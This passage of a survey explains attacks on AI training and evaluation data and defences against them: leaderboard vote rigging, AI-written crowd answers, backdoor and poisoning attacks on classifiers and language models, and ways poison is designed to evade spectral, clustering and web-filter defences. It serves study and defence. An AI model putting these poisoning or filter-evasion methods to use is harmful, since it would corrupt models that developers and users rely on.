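Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated attacks on a copy of 1.7 million past votes. They could raise a favoured model's rank with hundreds of votes by using every comparison, including those between two other models. Those votes also shift the favoured model's rank slightly, because all the scores depend on one another. An attacker who instead recognises the favoured model by its style and votes only for it can need more than 10,000 votes to gain a single place, because any one model appears in only about 1% of the comparisons.

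The defences were only partly effective. Suspending accounts that kept giving the same answer removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. A statistical test that compared each account with normal voters caught some cleverer attacks. But when the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, the test's accuracy dropped to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The worker with the 98% score poses the same problem. Discarding votes that contradicted the existing scores still left a gain of more than six places, and would also make the ranking slow to reflect real changes.

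In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested ways to manipulate model rankings, using about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. An attacker needed less than 2% of the votes to raise a model two or three places. Dishonest voting alone raised models by up to 20 places, and a combination of two other methods raised one by 45. They did not test these methods on the live site.

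In one of Fleisig and colleagues' attacks, the attacker finds a subject or language in which the favoured model does unusually well and enters many prompts of that type. Prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. Every vote can be sincere, so checking the voters' honesty would not catch the attack. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. The same attack would work on user ratings in training, where people who ask about only one subject can decide how the model answers on it.

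The number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes in the ranking, unlike the number of examples needed for a backdoor, because the score is an average and honest votes dilute dishonest ones. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so if 2% is still enough, a small gain there would take about 100,000 dishonest votes.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) expresses the price of such an attack as

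cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions, m is the number one account can perform without arousing suspicion, and the brackets mean rounding up. The last term is the one-time cost of a program that recognises the favoured model. A single vote costs next to nothing, so defenders mostly have to lower m and raise the price of an account. At 50 votes per account, 2,000 votes take 40 accounts, but they take 200 if the site allows only ten votes per account. Requiring a verified identity raises the price of each account, but it also puts off some honest voters.

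### Answers written by AI

Many crowd workers now have a chatbot write their answers, most of them presumably to save effort rather than to harm a model. The developer still pays for human judgment but gets the output of another model. This also makes a majority vote among workers less reliable. If 30% of the workers paste their questions into the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and on an item the chatbot gets wrong, they affect the vote as if they were colluding.

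Most measurements of how often crowd workers use AI to write their answers come from surveys, not from annotation for AI training. Xu and Malkin collected their data in mid-2025 and looked for participants who copied the questions and pasted in long answers, or who admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot, though they could not be certain who had. All of them had approval ratings above 98%, but a high rating is little evidence against AI use when the people who gave it did not notice the AI either.

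In the survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing AI-written answers. Common countermeasures were warnings (67.7%) and attention checks (61.3%). About one in seven of the 44 kept the AI-written answers and treated them like any others.

Attention checks are now weak protection against AI respondents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of quality checks over 6,000 trials. Small models can pass attention checks too. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) had three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters fill in a web survey by themselves on one ordinary machine. All three passed the attention checks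 on the survey's main pages in every run.

Questions that people and chatbots answer differently work better as checks. Xu and Malkin asked participants what shape a red ball is. Of the suspected AI answers, 80.4% called it a sphere or spherical, while most other participants wrote "round" or "circle". When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other participants. These differences will disappear once workers tell the chatbot to answer briefly and casually.

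An ordinary comprehension question also still helped separate suspected AI users from the others, even though every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. The suspected AI users got it right 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the others. Xu and Malkin think some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, compared nine AI agents that can complete a survey in a browser without help. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check caught all nine. One instruction hidden in the page caught the five agents built on an open-source framework in every run, but none of the four commercial agents. A log of pasted text caught two of the commercial agents every time and no others. Free-text answers were the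 best signal, and every agent's differed clearly from those of the 3,242 people who had taken the same survey. The agents' ratings and response times were much closer to those of the human participants.

Cost is a weak barrier to using agents. The human participants in that study earned £0.75 each. The agents cost at most $1.81 per survey to run. Several cost less than ten cents, and the cheapest cost only the electricity.

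Researchers disagree about whether many workers already use such agents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a test in which Prolific's detection tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. One of Rothschild's co-authors works for Prolific and led the test, and one of the agents tested was Prolific's own. Even so, the result is consistent with the low rate that Xu and Malkin found on the platform.

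Asking participants not to use AI may be enough on a good platform. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, they detected no AI use. But making AI harder to use does not necessarily produce better data. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants now gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. About one in seven also seem to have switched off the script that recorded their typing.

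## Statistical data cleaning: removing examples that look unusual

A developer who knows nothing about the contributors can still compare each example with the rest of the dataset and remove the ones that stand out. Researchers have developed this kind of cleaning mostly on small classifiers. It has worked well, but much less so when attackers planned for it.

### Cleaning meant for honest mistakes

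Duplicate removal is the simplest method. A program computes a hash of each document and keeps one document per hash. Looser versions also look for long runs of shared words. Developers remove duplicates mainly because repeated text wastes computation. Doing so would also stop an attacker who posted the same page 250 times, but the attacker could get around it by having a language model write 250 different versions of the page at almost no cost.

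Label-error detection flags examples whose labels have a low probability under a trained model. Suppose a picture of a dog is labeled "cat". From the other pictures, the model has learned to give "cat" a probability of only 2% here, so the loss on this example is −ln 0.02, or 3.9. A picture whose label gets 95% has a loss of 0.05. If the developer sorts the dataset from highest loss to lowest, the mislabeled examples collect at the top.

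Suppose an attacker adds 300 pictures of dogs, each with a small red square in the corner and the label "cat". The model learns that the square means "cat" and gives that label a probability of 95%, so the loss on the poisoned pictures is also 0.05. Almost all the evidence about the pattern comes from the attacker, as with the word "quillwort" in the toy spam filter. The filter that caught half of the James Bond poison in Wan and colleagues' experiment had this weakness.

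Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) argue in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that detectors of unusual data are suited to bad points that arise independently, as from natural noise, whereas an attacker can coordinate all of them. Past attacks are also an unreliable guide to future ones. For example, a shop can train a detector on transactions that its staff have marked as fraudulent, but the next fraudster may not behave like the last one.

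### Distance from the class centre

To measure how unusual an example is, a program first turns it into a list of numbers. For an email, these might be the counts of each word in the vocabulary. The centre of a class, μ, is the average of all the lists with that label. The sphere rule keeps an example x with label y only if it lies within a radius r of its own centre:

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r

This rule gives every word equal weight. With tens of thousands of words, most of the distance between an honest email and the centre comes from words that have nothing to do with spam. The radius therefore has to be large to keep honest emails, and an attacker can use all of that distance on the few words that help identify spam.

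The slab rule looks only along the line that joins the two class centres:

|(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_other)| ≤ s

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the centre of legitimate mail is at (0, 0) and the centre of spam is at (10, 0), a message at (6, 3) labelled "spam" is 5 away from the spam centre, so a sphere of radius 5 just includes it. Its slab score is |(−4) × 10 + 3 × 0|, or 40. If nearly all unpoisoned spam scores below 30, the slab rule removes the message because it lies too far towards legitimate mail.

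The developer sets r and s so that the rules discard a chosen share of each class, such as the most extreme 5%.

### 2017: how much damage can get past a rule

Tests against known attacks don't show how well a filter would handle an attack that nobody has tried yet. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculated a limit on the damage from any attack that a given filter would let through. They studied linear classifiers, which score each input by a weighted sum of its features, and attackers who want to raise the overall error rate.

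Let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For any setting θ of the classifier's weights, define

U(θ) = average loss on clean data + ε × largest loss on any example that passes the rule

Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean data and the surviving poison. Whatever the attacker plants, that total cannot exceed U(θ), because training could have picked θ. The loss on the clean data is part of the total, so it cannot exceed U(θ) either. If some θ has an average clean loss of 0.05, its loss on any permitted example is at most 0.2, and ε is 0.3, then U(θ) is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.11. No attack can push the trained model's average clean loss above that.

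To find a low U(θ), the program repeatedly picks the permitted example with the highest loss and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The examples it picks also form an attack. If the damage from this attack nearly equals the limit, no attack can do much more damage.

The guarantee holds only if new data resembles the clean training data, the rule doesn't throw out clean examples that matter, and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), which rules out neural networks. Calculating the guarantee also requires the clean data, so developers can use it to compare rules when designing a defense, but not to certify a dataset they already suspect.

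With the sphere and slab rules combined, the results depended heavily on the dataset. On handwritten ones and sevens, and on photographs of dogs and fish, the error rate stayed at or below 4% in every attack tested, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The guaranteed limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, poison equal to just 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, and the two class centres lie close together, which leaves an attacker a lot of room to add poison that passes both rules.

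These figures assume a defender who knows the true class centres. A real defender has to estimate them from data that includes the poison. When the team allowed for this, the digit classifier was still safe with up to 5% poison, but at 30% its error rose from 1% to 40%. The poisoned examples had shifted one estimated centre sideways, which rotated the line along which the slab rule measures.

### 2018: attacks built to pass

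A year later the same three researchers took the attacker's side. Koh and colleagues tested five rules, including sphere, slab, and removal by high loss. The fourth rule finds a few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and removes examples that lie far outside them. The fifth removes examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The attacker could add 3% poison, and the defender discarded 5% of each class, so a perfect filter could have removed all the poison.

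None of the older attacks the team tried got past the rules. The team's new attacks raised the error of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of an IMDB review classifier from 12% to 29%.

The attacks relied on two ideas. The first was to bunch the poisoned points together, which works against rules that depend on a few nearby points. Six poisoned emails in one spot are one another's nearest neighbours, so none of them looks isolated. Koh and colleagues proved that bunching does not weaken attacks on the linear classifiers they studied, since two distinct poisoned points, one in each class, can achieve whatever a varied set could. Removing duplicates would catch exact copies, but small random changes avoid this. Bunching does not work against the sphere and slab rules, because they depend on the class centres, which hardly move when only 3% of the data is poisoned.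 The second idea, used against these rules, was to search for the most harmful points within the limits they set.

An attacker can also avoid high loss on the poisoned examples. The attacker chooses a bad set of weights, then looks for poison that fits those weights well. If the attack works, the trained model has roughly those weights, so its loss on the poison is low.

Koh and colleagues favoured the attacker by assuming knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. When the defender trained the model slightly differently, removing high-loss examples prevented much of the damage, so keeping the details of cleaning and training private gives a developer some protection. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts, which need not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and a human reader might have noticed them. One of the attacks had no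 appreciable effect on handwritten-digit classification.

Part of the damage came from the way classifiers are ordinarily trained, which is to minimise a loss that can grow without limit, so a few extreme points can pull the weights a long way. Koh and colleagues note that if a program could directly minimise the number of wrong answers instead, an attacker controlling a share ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training set, or about 3 percentage points when ε is 3%.

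### Spectral signatures

In November 2018, the same month Koh and colleagues released their attacks, two other groups proposed ways to find backdoors using the poisoned model itself. Both methods use the network's internal summary of each input, a list of numbers called its representation. Because the network has learned to base its answer on the trigger, even a trigger of a few pixels changes these numbers substantially.

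Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a filter with five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the representations R(x) of all the examples with that label and subtract their average, R̄.
3. Find the direction v, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, along which the representations vary the most.
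4. Score each example by the square of its projection on that direction: score = [(R(x) − R̄) · v]².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch.

The number to remove is one and a half times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender thinks possible.

Suppose a spam filter's training set has 100 messages labeled "legitimate", each represented by two numbers. The 96 honest messages are spread evenly over four positions. An attacker plants the other four, at first all at (0, 10).

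| Messages | Position | Score with the poison at (0, 10) | Score with the poison at (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 honest | (2, 0) | 0.16 | 4 |
| 24 honest | (−2, 0) | 0.16 | 4 |
| 24 honest | (0, 1) | 0.36 | 0 |
| 24 honest | (0, −1) | 1.96 | 0 |
| 4 poisoned | see column heading | 92.16 | 0 |

With the poison at (0, 10), the average position is (0, 0.4). The mean squared deviation is 1.92 for the first number and 4.32 for the second, so v points along the second. Each poisoned message scores (10 − 0.4)² = 92.16, while no honest one scores above 1.96. The filter removes all four poisoned messages and two honest ones.

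Next, the attacker uses a weaker trigger, which puts the poison at (0, 5). The deviation of the second number drops to 1.44, while that of the first stays at 1.92, so v now points along the first. The poisoned messages are average on that number, so they score zero, and the filter removes six honest messages and none of the poison. The poison is still much further from the centre than any honest message, so a sphere rule would catch it here. That rule would be less reliable in a real network, where a representation has many numbers and ordinary variation in all of them adds to the distance. Tran and colleagues found a lot of overlap when they compared clean and poisoned images by the size of their representations.

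In the example, the poison determines v only if its share of the messages times the square of its distance is large enough. Planting fewer messages therefore also hides them, and a single one at (0, 10) would have escaped. Tran and colleagues proved that their method works whenever

distance² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the distance is between the average clean and average poisoned representation, σ² is an upper limit on the ordinary variance in any direction, and ε is now the poisoned share of the class. At a share of 5%, the distance has to be about 11 times σ. At 0.1% it has to be about 77 times σ. The method may still work below this distance, as it did in the example, but the guarantee soon demands an enormous separation as the poison gets scarcer.

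Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They poisoned one class by adding 250 or 500 images that contained a trigger. In most runs the method removed all or nearly all of the added images. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% rate for a network with no backdoor.

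The defender doesn't know which class is the target, so the procedure removes images from all ten. Assuming at most 250 images are poisoned, it discards 3,750. The network's accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%, which suggests that CIFAR-10 has more images than the network needs.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies the method to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending in their data. It leaves out the squaring and flags only examples that score far above the average. Since v and −v describe the same direction equally well, the poisoned examples could instead score far below the average, and anyone using this version has to rule that out.

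### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar observation. A poisoned network may classify both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but for different reasons, and the difference should show in its activations, the numbers its internal units produce.

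Their program records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, sorts the examples by label, and reduces each record to ten numbers. It then uses the k-means algorithm to divide each class into two clusters. The algorithm starts with two trial centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

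K-means always finds two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether either of them is poison. Chen and colleagues offer three tests:

- Size. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while poison making up 15% of a class usually produced a cluster of about 15%.
- Fit. A measure called the silhouette score compares how close examples are to their own cluster and to the other one. A high score means that there really are two groups.
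- Retraining. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and has it classify that cluster. It mostly gives honest examples their original label, but it sees a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign.

Clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. Clustering the raw digit images instead gave an accuracy of only 59%. The retraining test worked best, and the fit test was the least clear-cut because one poisoned class had the same silhouette score as its clean version.

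In the reviews, the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of favourable reviews labelled "negative". One cluster contained 479 reviews, and its most typical words included "good", "fun" and the signature, so a person could easily see what had happened. The defender can then correct the labels instead of deleting the examples. On the digits, further training removed the backdoor in 14 passes through the relabelled examples, while training a new network took 80 passes through the whole dataset.

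The poison in these tests made up between 10% and about a third of the target class. If only one example in a million were poisoned, k-means would divide the class by something else, and the size test would reveal little about poisoning. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering also separates poisoned and clean images poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture. Tran and colleagues had removed backdoors of that kind using a different statistic, so the choice of statistic matters as well as the trigger.

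*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) described a way for attackers to get round Chen and colleagues' method. Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way to do this, because the attacker does not control how the developer trains the network. Qi, Xie and colleagues first confirmed that a wide range of published attacks separate poisoned from clean examples in the network's representations. They then designed poison that weakens the link between trigger and label during training and varies the trigger from one example to the next. The backdoor still worked, but the separation shrank and the detectors that rely on it performed poorly.

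### From labelled pictures to language-model data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both examine a dataset one label at a time. Pretraining text has no labels, so all of it would form a single class in which the poison is very rare. In the 250-document experiment, a share of 0.00016% was enough to create the gibberish backdoor in the largest model. At that share, the guarantee of Tran and colleagues would require a separation of about 1,900 times σ. A developer could raise the share by examining documents in small groups, such as all the pages from one website. If a group of 10,000 documents contained all 250 poisoned ones, the share would be 2.5%, but an attacker who expected this would spread them over many sites.

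The methods also need a model that has already learned the backdoor from the poisoned data, and then a second training run with the poison removed. Training twice is affordable for a small image classifier, but for a large language model it would roughly double the biggest cost of development. The developer could avoid this by training a small model to detect the poison, and hoping that it had learned the same backdoor.

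Two tests from 2026 used fine-tuning sets, which are smaller. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiment on leaked training questions, the best outlier detector found 38 of 98 poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues tried activation clustering, spectral signatures and two related methods on their pro-United Kingdom data and similar sets, and none removed the poison.

That failure is weaker evidence against the defense than it seems. Unless they stated otherwise, every example in their datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. They also took their representations from a general-purpose text encoder that had never trained on the poison, whereas Tran and colleagues' method relies on that training to amplify the trigger.

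### Can a planted pattern be told from a natural one?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the problem is not limited to any particular statistic. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the result tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added to them. This fits the usual definition of a backdoor, yet every label was correct, and an honestly collected dataset could well contain cats in hats.

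An attacker may not have to plant anything. In the unaltered ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network answer "tennis ball", and in CIFAR-10, antlers make it more likely to answer "deer". A trigger is a pattern that the network has learned to associate with an answer, and unpoisoned data is full of such patterns. Since nobody has a mathematical description of what unpoisoned pictures look like, planted patterns can't be distinguished from natural ones using the data alone. By this argument, any method that claims to find backdoors must assume something about the attack or the data.

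*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined backdoors in networks that nobody had poisoned. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets of images with these natural triggers from sets without them, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than those with triggers.

The premise that nobody can describe honest data is true of photographs in general and of web text, but less so of narrower collections. Anyone can see that a stop sign labeled "speed limit" is wrong, and no honest source would produce hundreds of reviews that end in the same made-up signature. The argument also concerns only the examples themselves, so it doesn't apply to a defender who knows when each one arrived or who sent it. Koh and colleagues describe an early cleaning method from 2008 that used arrival times, on the assumption that an attack fills only a short part of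 a long collection period.

A network that labels a dog as a cat because the dog is wearing a hat is unreliable whether or not an attacker planted the pattern, so the developer arguably should fix it. But a cleaning program that removed every pattern linking a single feature to a label would remove much of what the network needs to learn, such as that antlers are good evidence of a deer.

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and each assumption suggests a way to defeat the defence:

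| What the defence assumes | How an attacker can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network | Design poison that suppresses the separation |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | Use a large natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the network with clean ones | Use correctly labelled pictures |
| Every pattern the network needs occurs in more examples than the attacker can plant | None needed, since real data already breaks it |

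Training methods that guarantee a result despite a limited number of poisoned examples rely on the last assumption. It is unrealistic for most data because many useful patterns are rare.

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the dataset. Let g(k) be how confidently the network gives the label on examples with a certain pattern when its training set contained k other examples with that pattern. The strength of the pattern is

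s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the result. A backdoor has to be strong in this sense at some point, because the network starts with no response to the trigger and a modest number of examples gives it a reliable one. If some natural pattern is stronger still, an attacker could have used that one instead. This ties the assumption to the success of the attack, so it is harder to evade than an assumption about shape or size.

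Khaddaj and colleagues estimated strengths by training 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and comparing the results. They then searched for groups of images that strongly affect one another and usually removed the top-scoring 10% of the dataset. In eight attacks, networks trained on the remaining images correctly classified between 83% and 85% of pictures with the trigger. In the hardest case, networks had correctly classified 11% of these pictures without a defence and 13% with spectral signatures. Activation clustering did no better than spectral signatures.

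Another method, which looks for examples that do not help the network with the rest of the data, beat theirs in six of the eight attacks. It did clearly worse in one of the other two, scoring 71% against their 85% when correctly labelled poison made up 10% of the dataset.

Their assumption also failed once, when 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the dataset then contained so much poison that one more example made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller random subsets solved the problem, but the researchers found the cause by looking at images they knew to be poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which result to trust. The method is also impractical for large language models, because nobody can train 100,000 copies of one.

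### What cleaning throws away

All of these scores measure how unusual an example is, and honest examples can be unusual too. If the four poisoned messages at (0, 10) in the worked example were instead honest messages in Scots, every number in that column of the table would stay the same, and the filter would remove all four. These methods can flag examples of a minority dialect, or examples about a rare disease or a small religion, as attacks because each forms a compact group some distance from the majority.

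The loss is easy to overlook because developers usually judge a filter by average accuracy. Suppose 3% of a chatbot's users write in a dialect that cleaning has removed from the training data, and the share of good answers they receive falls from 90% to 60%. The overall share falls by only 0.9 percentage points (0.03 × 30), which could be mistaken for random variation. Khaddaj and colleagues found that their cleaning reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 points. They do not consider this substantial, but readers cannot tell from an average whether a few kinds of picture account for most of the loss.

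Their example of a strong pattern is a rare breed of dog, since each added picture quickly improves the network's accuracy on that breed. A program that removes the strongest patterns would therefore tend to remove the pictures that teach the network the most.

Tran and colleagues tested their filter on a mixed class by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and it still found the poison. Activation clustering also worked on a class containing many kinds of warning sign. These results are reassuring about large subgroups and about poison that makes up a good part of a class. Neither test measured how many clean examples of a rare kind the filter removed.

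Removing rare material can also help a later attacker, because a filter that removes pages on an obscure subject leaves fewer legitimate ones to counter a false claim. Koh and colleagues mention a more direct possibility, which they did not test, in which an attacker places poison to make the filter discard especially useful clean examples.

A developer can avoid some of the damage by setting thresholds separately for each language or subject, so that a message in Scots is compared only with other messages in Scots. This makes the groups smaller, though, so a given number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of any group they fall in. The developer could instead have people look at a sample of what the filter flagged before deleting anything. In the film-review experiment, a list of typical words was enough to expose the poison, and reviewers would see at once from a similar list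 that the Scots messages were harmless.

A more expensive option is to collect a small trusted set of examples that people have checked, and to compare all other examples with it. One early filter rejected an example if adding it to the trusted set changed the resulting model too much. As long as the trusted set contains no poison, poison elsewhere in the data cannot shift the centres from which the filter measures. But the filter will reject whatever the trusted set lacks. Koh and colleagues left open whether using a small trusted set can stop attackers without rejecting clean examples unlike those in the set.

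## Filtering text by its content: quality rules, language-model judges and rewriting

The statistical methods compare examples as lists of numbers, regardless of what the text says. Filters for web text check the words themselves, but mostly to find junk. A developer can also have a language model read every document, either to decide whether to keep it or to rewrite it.

### What a web-text pipeline removes

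The Olmo pipeline described earlier strips boilerplate from each page, then removes obvious junk, text in the wrong language, duplicates and pages with low quality scores. Some tests are very simple. For example, a page counts as English if its estimated probability of being English is above 65% and it contains at least two very common English words. The quality score threshold differs by topic.

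These filters save computation and make the model more fluent, but none of them checks whether a page is true or why somebody wrote it. Developers usually train a quality classifier to recognise pages that resemble Wikipedia or teaching material, and a well-written false statement can resemble them too. Graf and colleagues had a language model write a comment claiming gravity does not exist in Australia, and put it into a saved copy of a web page. The page passed with a quality score almost 300 times the threshold for its topic.

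Newer pipelines add safety filters, but these don't target poisoning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the Beam language model removed near-duplicates to reduce memorisation, and filtered out sexual content and personal data. They plan to add filters for other harms. A polite comment praising one car maker would pass all of these checks.

### How often a planted comment gets through

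Graf and colleagues measured how much protection such filters give anyway. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that text planted in the comments under a web page ends up in a training set:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

To estimate the first probability, they searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software. For the other two, they replaced the real comments on saved pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the modified pages through the Olmo pipeline's software. Each percentage below is a share of what reached that step.

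| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| Page accepts comments | 3.4% |
| Planted text survives extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Removing duplicates made no further difference.

The filters stop about 19 in 20 pages with planted comments, mostly because they reject most pages with comments, whatever the comments say. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. An attacker also has limited gains from practising on a public filter, because the filters are applied to the whole page and a commenter writes only a small part of it. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with the filter results as feedback, the survival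 rate did not significantly improve.

The figure of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo data, 0.067%, but the comparison is rough. The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, whereas the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Since the filters also discard many clean pages, the planted comments would make up more than 0.13% of what is left. The two figures measure how much of the data each route exposes. A single attacker could change less, because nobody could comment on every page that accepts comments or edit all of Wikipedia.

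An attacker may need to get only 250 documents into the training set, the number that produced the gibberish backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimate that this would mean trying between 100,000 and a million pages. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comments. On pages with comments, about 4% of planted comments get through, so about 6,300 comments would be enough. But the estimate is for short, fluent text. A comment with several hundred random tokens, like the documents in the gibberish experiment, would be more likely to fail the rules about symbols, and a site's owner would be more likely to delete it.

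The researchers posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming them, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators or software that blocks automated posting. It also includes pages where commenters need an account. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comments, only 23% accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the 0.13% would fall to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. Graf and colleagues also tested only one pipeline. Another developer's filters could be stricter or looser, and the large AI companies may not crawl the same pages as Common Crawl.

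Developers could reduce the risk at the extraction step by removing comments or filtering them separately from the main text, but they would lose some useful material, such as readers' corrections to a recipe. A milder option is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare two crawls of the same page and treat comments added between them as riskier.

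### Why adverts fail and what rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in over a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages. Adverts could otherwise be another way to put text on other people's pages, since an advertising network places them without the site owner choosing each one. About 93% of the slots were empty containers. A visitor's browser fills these by running a script when the page opens, but Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts.

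They then visited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run them. This time most slots filled up, but 76% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but it was all links generated by Google or stray pieces of code, and none was written by advertisers. Browsers isolate adverts for security reasons unrelated to AI, but this also keeps them out of training data. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles, which a publisher puts into the page itself.

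Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test the effect on planted text, Graf and colleagues took poisoned pages that had passed every filter and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters planted after a trigger survived in only 1.2% of the documents, and instructions repeated word for word survived in 1.0%. When the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the content of the answer survived in 70%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65%.

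A good rewrite changes the wording and keeps the meaning, so it destroys any attack that depends on an exact string. This makes rewriting a promising defence against backdoors with rare triggers. It does much less against a false or biased claim, because the claim is part of the meaning that the rewriting model is supposed to preserve. The rewrite may even be more convincing than the original, since it reads like an encyclopedia.

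### What the surviving comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues ran the brand bias tests described earlier on models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on data with planted comparisons, then fine-tuned it on clean conversations. The table shows how many percentage points each model's preference for the favoured company rose when planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

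| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the largest about 14% when the planted text was laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily find. When the planted text was plain text without user and assistant labels, the largest model kept no measurable bias after fine-tuning.

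Before fine-tuning, larger models were more sensitive to small amounts of poison. When planted text made up only 0.001% of the tokens, the bias was 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest. This may be because the larger models trained on more text, so the largest trained on about 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest.

The decline after fine-tuning is encouraging, but it is uncertain how far it continues, because even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. The remaining effects of two or three points are averages over only three pairs of companies and do not rise steadily with the amount of poison, so some may be noise. The test also compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared sentences, and a small shift in their relative probability might never show up in the model's answers.

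### Language models as judges

A language-model judge is a model instructed to read each text and flag the unacceptable ones. Unlike a list of banned words, it can follow an argument or recognise a paraphrase, but it costs much more to run. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove information about weapons of mass destruction from pretraining data. They compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but was too expensive for them to run over a whole pretraining set. A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

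The ranking did not hold on real pretraining data. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet rechecked the small model's decisions, filtering no longer reduced the trained model's harmful knowledge, and the small model alone worked better. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the made-up test documents. A judge's score on made-up documents is therefore weak evidence of how well it will filter a real dataset.

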